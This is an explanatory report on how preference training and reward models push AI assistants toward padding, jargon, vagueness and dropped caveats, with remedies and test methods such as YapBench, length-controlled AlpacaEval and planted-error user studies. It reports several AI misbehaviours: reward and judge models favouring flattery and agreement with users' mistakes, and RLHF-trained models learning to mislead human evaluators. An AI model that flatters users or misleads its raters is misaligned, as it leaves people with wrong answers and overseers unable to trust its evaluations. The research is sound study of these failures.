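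Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies can give identical results whether the correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. The differences appear when the trained assistant writes replies unlike those in the set.

In a retest, a published correction for length bias cut the average correlation between score and length across all replies to all questions from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares replies to the same question, and within each question, the four newest reward models gave higher scores to shorter replies after the correction. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

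Of 30 published methods for correcting such biases, none had enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than shifted it to another trait. Twelve did show that the trained model's replies had improved, but their developers hadn't tracked what else had changed. The researchers recommend measuring at least the length and confidence of replies after training and how much they agree with the user.

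### Which background gains and which loses

Training can also replace useful background with useless background while the length stays the same.

*Relying on the Unreliable* found that human raters in several public preference datasets chose texts with expressions of uncertainty 9% less often than plain ones. The raters also slightly preferred plain texts to ones with phrases like "I'm certain". A reward model trained on these datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86.

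By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in reward between plain and uncertain openings means the plain one should win more than 99% of the time. The reward model scored only opening phrases such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so the figure may not apply to whole replies. Still, it suggests that a small human preference became a very large penalty for uncertain openings.

That reward model is the oldest of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, but the newer ones also gave hedged answers lower scores. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. Training an assistant with reward models like these would teach it not to hedge, even on the answers most likely to be wrong, where hedges help readers most.

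Reward models can also score a correction below a reply that agrees with the user's mistake. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested then favored agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. A taxpayer who writes "I have an extension, so I can pay in October, right?" is making this kind of suggestion, and the reply that scores best may be one that agrees.

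Preference training may also discourage clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters usually judge a single reply without seeing the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user asks when taxes are due, and a rater compares the replies "15 April" and "Which country do you file in?" Only the first gives an answer, and to an American rater it looks correct. The researchers suspect that judging single replies teaches models to guess, but they didn't measure whether raters prefer guesses.

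A reward model built from 3.8 million judgments of single replies was used to train three small models to ask better questions. The results improved for one model, barely improved for another and got slightly worse for the third. This shows only that such a reward model is poor at telling useful questions from useless ones.

People in conversation ask clarifying questions, acknowledge what they have heard and follow it up. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 real conversations in which one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or seeking a donation, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point. The model was 77.5% less likely than the humans to clarify, acknowledge or follow up. For instance, the English teachers asked clarifying questions in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for the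 model.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training makes models less likely to ask follow-up questions, acknowledge the other person or ask for clarification. One of their comparisons, between Mistral models with and without preference training, gave mixed results. In the emotional support conversations, the preference-trained version asked fewer follow-up questions (16% of messages, compared with 20%) but acknowledged the other person more often (19%, compared with 12%). Both versions almost never asked for clarification. A prompt meant to bring models closer to the human supporters made GPT-3.5 ask too many follow-up questions, raising the rate from 11% of messages to 42%, compared with 28% for the humans. All of these models are now old.

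Preference training tends to favor lists, jargon and vague statements. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon. For each pair, they compared the scores of four reward models with the majority view of three people.

The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, and disagreed with the reward models on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed with the models more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. An assistant trained on these scores would write "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" where a reader wanted "helps keep your blood pressure healthy".

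The preference data again showed only a mild preference in the same direction. When only one reply in a pair had jargon, human raters chose it 54% of the time. When only one had a list, they chose it 66% of the time.

Preference training may reward vagueness because a rater can't mark a vague statement wrong. "Tax deadlines depend on your circumstances, so it's wise to plan ahead" is true in every country and every year. Like a disclaimer, it gives the reader nothing to act on, but a developer who counts caveats by their tone could mistake it for a useful caveat.

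Models used as judges have preferences similar to people's, but they favor flattery and agreement more strongly. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which picked replies that flattered or agreed with the user roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Replacing human raters with models could therefore make an assistant less likely to correct a taxpayer's mistake.

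### Remedies and what they cost

Collecting more of the same ratings may not help, because training can also make mistakes harder for raters to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF (2024)* reports that people who evaluated a model's answers to questions were wrong 42.9% of the time before preference training (here, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and 58.5% of the time after it. They approved more wrong answers after the training, so using those approvals to train the model further would reward its errors.

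Length penalties are the simplest remedy. In two of the three settings that Singhal and colleagues tried, subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped the training from working. In the third, replies fell from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with replies from ordinary training.

Too strong a penalty also removes good background. In the tax example, a penalty of half a point per 100 words would cancel the raters' length bias exactly, but a developer can't observe that bias directly and might set the penalty at a full point. The 60-word reply would then score 0.7, while a bare "15 April" with a quality of 0.75 would score 0.74, so the assistant would learn to drop the payment caveat. Multiplying scores, as Li and colleagues do, removes the incentive to write short, worthless replies, but it doesn't distinguish caveats from pleasantries either.

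Developers can instead correct the reward model, for example by balancing its training data so that longer replies win no more often than shorter ones. When Singhal and colleagues did this for technical questions, replies were 42% shorter than after ordinary training and won 57% of comparisons. For general questions, the resulting reward model agreed with raters only 53% of the time, because the model trained on unbalanced data had learned mostly to favor length.

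Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that marked the padded, vague or jargon-filled version as the worse one. The reward models then disagreed with the majority of people 32.5% of the time on average across the five features, down from 39.4%.

Fein and colleagues edited the reward models without retraining them. They compared a model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, took the average difference, and removed that component whenever the model scored a reply. After this edit, the reward models scored the plain version of an answer higher on questions they had judged correctly, and the hedged version higher on questions they had got wrong. An assistant trained with the edited models might put its hedges where readers need them, but the researchers only used the models to score and select replies, not to train an assistant. The method failed on agreement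 with the user, because removing the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions also removed the reward for agreeing with right ones.

A more thorough remedy is to judge a reply by the conversation that follows it. Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated users who answered the assistant's clarifying question, let the assistant reply again, and ranked the question by how many of those users got the answer they wanted. They preferred a direct answer if it did equally well, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needlessly. The table shows how well the final answers matched what users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

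| | Assistant turns per question | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, ranked by single-reply ratings | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, ranked by outcome | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, ranked by outcome | About 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Asking every time gave the best answers, but every user had to reply to a question first. The models that chose when to ask did so about 60% of the time and kept only around a third of the gain. They also chose poorly. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human labels of question ambiguity 54% of the time, compared with 52% for asking at random.

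The gains may also be larger than real users would get. Asking a clarifying question improved the results even when the original question had only one answer, so there was nothing to clarify. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, and although the researchers discarded replies that stated it outright, the remaining replies could still hint at it. A real user who asks when their tax is due doesn't know the answer, so they can't hint at it.

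Later outcomes are harder to use. The best measure of the payment caveat is whether people with extensions pay in April, but a developer would have to wait months for the result and need access to tax records. Looking at one more turn of the conversation is a practical substitute, though it misses taxpayers who read "15 October", close the window and pay late.

Another option is to train on questions whose answers software can check, which removes the influence of raters' taste but doesn't necessarily stop the padding. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths this way, its solutions to one set of problems grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. With rescaling, it used 1,764 tokens and got 94.0% right. Most of those tokens are intermediate working that a product could hide from the reader.

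The larger drawback is that the software checks only what its designers specified. It would give "15 April" full marks with or without the payment caveat, so training would not reinforce including it. A developer could add marks for particular caveats, but someone would have to decide in advance which questions need which ones. Rewarding replies that a reader can verify, through a source or a short worked step, would come closer to what people need. It would also make some replies longer, and the developer would need a judge of what counts as verifiable, who could be fooled in the same way as the raters.

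Developers can also teach brevity before preference training by training the model on concise examples. DatologyAI did this with small models that answer questions about images (*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, 2026). Its largest model averaged about 30 tokens per reply and got 69.1% of answers right, while a similar-sized Qwen model used 1,284 tokens and got 70.4% right. DatologyAI sells data selection, so it has an interest in the result, and its tests scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for a useful caveat. A model that learns from thousands of short, correct answers will also learn to leave out the payment rule, unless the examples include some in which the short answer needs it.

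## How to test whether the amount is right

The most informative tests of background need people and may take weeks, so it makes sense to start with tests that software can run in minutes and save the slow ones for versions of the assistant that pass those.

### Counting surplus text

The cheapest test compares each reply with the shortest one that would do. YapBench, which Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, does this for 304 prompts. The researchers wrote the shortest correct, clear and sufficient answer to each prompt, and defined a reply's excess length as

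max(0, characters in the reply − characters in the shortest answer)

For "Who wrote 1984?", the shortest answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its excess is 12.

The prompts include 126 simple factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 messages too unclear to act on, such as "fix this" or "42". The best reply to an unclear message is usually a brief request for clarification. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three groups. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

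| Model (rank) | Unclear messages | Factual questions | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1) | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 (9) | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (11) | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 (14) | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (68) | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 (76) | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The separate columns are more useful than the overall score. GPT-5 added less to factual answers than any other model, but its typical reply to an unclear message was more than 270 characters too long. Letting a model reason first had no consistent effect, since it halved DeepSeek V3.2's overall excess but tripled Qwen-Plus's.

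A good score doesn't mean that an assistant is good, since GPT-3.5 Turbo came first. Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether the replies were right, because they had chosen prompts that almost any model can answer. Skipping that check is reasonable for questions about capital cities, but the same measure would fail on the tax question, for example if a developer used "15 April" as the shortest answer.

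| Reply | Excess | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "15 April" | 0 | The country and the payment rule |
| "15 May" | 0 | The right date, the country and the payment rule |
| "Great question! Your tax return is due on 15 April. Just ask if you need extra help." | 76 | The country and the payment rule |
| "In the US, 15 April. An extension gives you more time to file, not more time to pay." | 76 | Nothing important |

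The padded reply and the useful one get the same score, while the wrong date gets a perfect one. A blank reply would too.

Some of YapBench's examples have this problem. When asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low rain and snow, rather than heat, make a place a desert. Borisov and colleagues present this as a failure of brevity, but a reader who expected the Sahara might take a bare "Antarctica" for a mistake. In another, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter than Mercury, although the figures in the same reply put Pluto at less than half Mercury's width. That false sentence adds only as much to the score as a pleasantry of the same length, though it does more harm.

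YapBench counts excess but not omissions, so a developer needs to count omissions separately. For each test question, someone can list the background that a reply must include, and people or a judge model can mark which items are missing. A new version of the assistant is better if its excess falls and its omissions don't rise. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts for which detail is useful, so that the benchmark doesn't reward models for being too brief.

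### Preference tests with length removed

A list of required items covers only what its writer thought of. Preference tests don't need a list, because judges pick the better of two replies. But the judges' length bias distorts the results, as it does in training.

AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length easily swayed the judge. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary replies 64% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, but only 23% of the time when told to be concise.

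To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's past choices:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first term reflects how good the model is compared with GPT-4 Turbo, the second depends on the difference in length between the two replies, and the third accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The researchers then set the length term to zero and recalculated the chance of winning to estimate how often the judge would have picked the model's replies if they had been as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

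For the padded tax reply in the earlier example, setting the length term to zero would cut the win rate from 65% to 40%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 42% with the concise instruction to 52% with the detailed one. Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Those models are now old, and the rise narrowly missed statistical significance. Chatbot Arena's voters also favored longer answers, and its ranking didn't yet correct for that. The closer agreement may therefore mean only that the judge model had been more biased toward length than people were.

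A length correction can also reward replies for being too short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's replies to a few characters, keeping only the especially good ones at full length. This set of replies won 4% of comparisons before the correction and 26% after it, because the formula attributed the losses to length. Limiting the effect that the formula could attribute to length reduced the corrected win rate to 12%.

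### Style control in public rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, asks people to vote between replies from two unnamed models and ranks the models by those votes. In 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced a similar correction called style control, described by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula used to rank the models. Of these, length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

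According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still uses style control, but not everywhere by default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site made uncorrected scores the default for search assistants, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena began correcting some votes for two other biases, one towards the reply on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

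Since July 2026, visitors to Arena have also been able to turn on a correction for factual accuracy. Accuracy then counts for 25% of the score by default, and people's preferences for the rest. But the correction checks only the claims a reply makes, so the true but misleading "15 October" would still pass.

Developers who use a model as the judge shouldn't have it judge its own replies. Arena reported in September 2026 that models prefer their own replies 70% more often than people do.

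### How a length correction can remove useful content

Suppose two assistants are identical except that the first adds a useful caveat to half of its answers. Judges pick its reply 70% of the time with the caveat and 50% of the time without it, so it wins 60% overall. Its advantage appears only when its reply is longer, so the formula attributes the whole advantage to length. Setting the length term to zero lowers its win rate to 50%, so it gets no credit for the useful caveats.

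Suppose the first assistant adds pleasantries instead, and they sway the judges just as much. The right result would now be 50%, but the votes and word counts would be the same as before, so no formula that uses only votes and lengths can tell the two cases apart.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that the effects of length and quality are hard to separate, since writing out the reasoning for a hard question, for example, can make a reply both longer and better. They want to run randomized trials, which a developer can also do on a small scale. Judges could compare two versions of the same answer, one with a caveat and one with filler of equal length. If they prefer the version with the caveat, they must value something other than length.

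Sometimes two models' replies differ so much in length that no correction for length is reliable. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* found that the lengths of replies from its largest model and the similar-sized Qwen model overlapped by only 2.2%, too little to compare the two at equal length.

### Testing people with planted errors

Even a perfect preference test measures only what judges like. Researchers can learn more by giving people some answers they know to be wrong and recording what people do. The experiments by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues and by Friedman and colleagues are useful models, but a new test should vary the amount of background while keeping the answers, including their errors, the same.

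Four measures matter most:

- **Acceptance of right answers** is the share of right answers that people adopt. A low figure means underreliance.
- **Acceptance of wrong answers** is the share of wrong answers that people adopt. A high figure means overreliance.
- **Final accuracy** is the share of questions that people end up getting right, with or without the assistant's answer.
- **Time taken** runs from the question to the person's final answer and includes any checking.

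How often people accept an assistant's answer can overstate its influence, because some would have given the same answer without it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that avoid this by comparing people's answers before and after they see the assistant's. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the assistant's. For numbers, the weight of advice is how far people move towards the assistant's figure, as a fraction of the gap between that figure and their first guess. Someone who guesses a $40 penalty, sees the assistant's figure of $100 and settles on $85 has moved $45 of the $60 gap, a weight of 0.75. But guessing first makes people think about the question, which may itself reduce overreliance.

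To see how the measures combine, suppose people who see only the answer accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 96% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. After rejecting an answer, they look for their own, may come back to the one they rejected, and end up right 40% of the time.

If the assistant is right 80% of the time, people given bare answers accept a right answer in 72% of cases. They reject the answer in another 14% of cases (8% where it was right and 6% where it was wrong). They then get 40% of those cases right, which adds 5.6 points and brings their final accuracy to 77.6%.

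| Assistant's accuracy | Bare answers | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| 50% | 53.0% | 51.8% |

Explanations help when the assistant is right 80% of the time, do harm when it is right half the time, and make no net difference at 62.5%. Whether to explain therefore depends on how often the assistant is right, which can vary between subjects. An assistant that is nearly always right about filing dates but often wrong about obscure exemptions might explain the dates and give only a link for the exemptions.

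This is also why a test should report the two acceptance rates separately. Researchers often make half of the answers wrong to collect enough reactions to errors. The final accuracy in such a test would favor bare answers here, even if the real assistant was right 80% of the time. With the separate rates, a developer can recalculate the result for the real assistant. The new result is only approximate, because people who keep seeing errors may become warier.

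Whether to add an explanation can also depend on how much time it saves. At 80% accuracy, people reject 14% of bare answers but only 6.2% of explained ones. If each rejection leads to 5 minutes of work, an explanation saves 23 seconds on average, slightly more than the 20 seconds it might take to read.

A developer would need about 120 people for each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 85%, if each person judged one wrong answer. Detecting the rise from 90% to 96% for right answers would take about 280 people for each style.

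The planted errors should include omissions, such as an answer of "15 October" that leaves out the payment rule. People are right to accept that date, so acceptance rates won't reveal a problem. Researchers also need to ask people when they would pay. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly recommend measuring whether people achieve their goal, days or weeks later if necessary.

### What to look for in logs

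Once people are using the assistant, its logs can show problems that the tests missed. Most signs have more than one explanation, though.

| Sign | Possible problem | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many users ask the same follow-up question, such as "Do I have to pay by then too?" | Too little: the reply lacks a common caveat | Users are curious about a related subject |
| Users correct an assumption, as in "I'm in the UK" | Too little: the assistant should have asked or covered another reading | The assistant stated its assumption clearly enough for users to notice |
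| Users write "just the date" or "shorter, please" | Too much: the reply is padded | Users need a particular format |
| Users ask for something that the reply already included | Too much: other text buried it | The wording was unclear |
| Users copy long passages without reviewing them | Too much: polished background makes checking seem unnecessary | The answer is right and users are saving time |

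Corrections are especially easy to misread. In the earlier example, 20% of the people who asked the tax question filed outside the US, so if the assistant replies "In the US, 15 April", up to 200 in every 1,000 users may correct it. If it replies only "15 April", far fewer will notice the mistake. A developer who tried to minimize corrections might therefore remove the words "in the US".

Counting only how well an assistant recovers from corrections is misleading too. Arena scores agents (models that carry out tasks) partly on signs in their logs, such as praise, complaints and how the agents respond to corrections. The corrections part of the score originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to credit models for getting things right the first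 time.

The best evidence on copying comes from *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 77 people ranked survival equipment, summarized an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had told to give plausible false information and stand by it. The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and looked for patterns among people whose final work showed more influence from the false information and among those whose work showed less.

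When planning the trip, the more overreliant participants often pasted text five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs they didn't edit. The less overreliant participants pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. On the ranking task, some overreliant participants went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. Less overreliant participants also tended to read the task carefully before they began and to edit particular words and sentences.

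Follow-up questions don't always mean that users are checking the answer. In a fifth pattern, nine participants paused over the ranking task, apparently in doubt, and then questioned the chatbot, but they tended to accept its answer anyway. One wrote that "it convinced me" after they discussed their disagreement.

These signs are too weak to identify overreliance in a single conversation. Liu and colleagues gave each person one score per task, so they can't show that someone was overreliant at the moment of pasting. The 15-minute limit may also have made people hurry. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

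They also knew which information was false, but a developer reading ordinary logs doesn't. The developer can select conversations where users copied an answer without editing it, then check whether those answers were right. To learn whether background is the cause, the developer can give randomly chosen users a different amount and compare how often they and the other users copy wrong answers.
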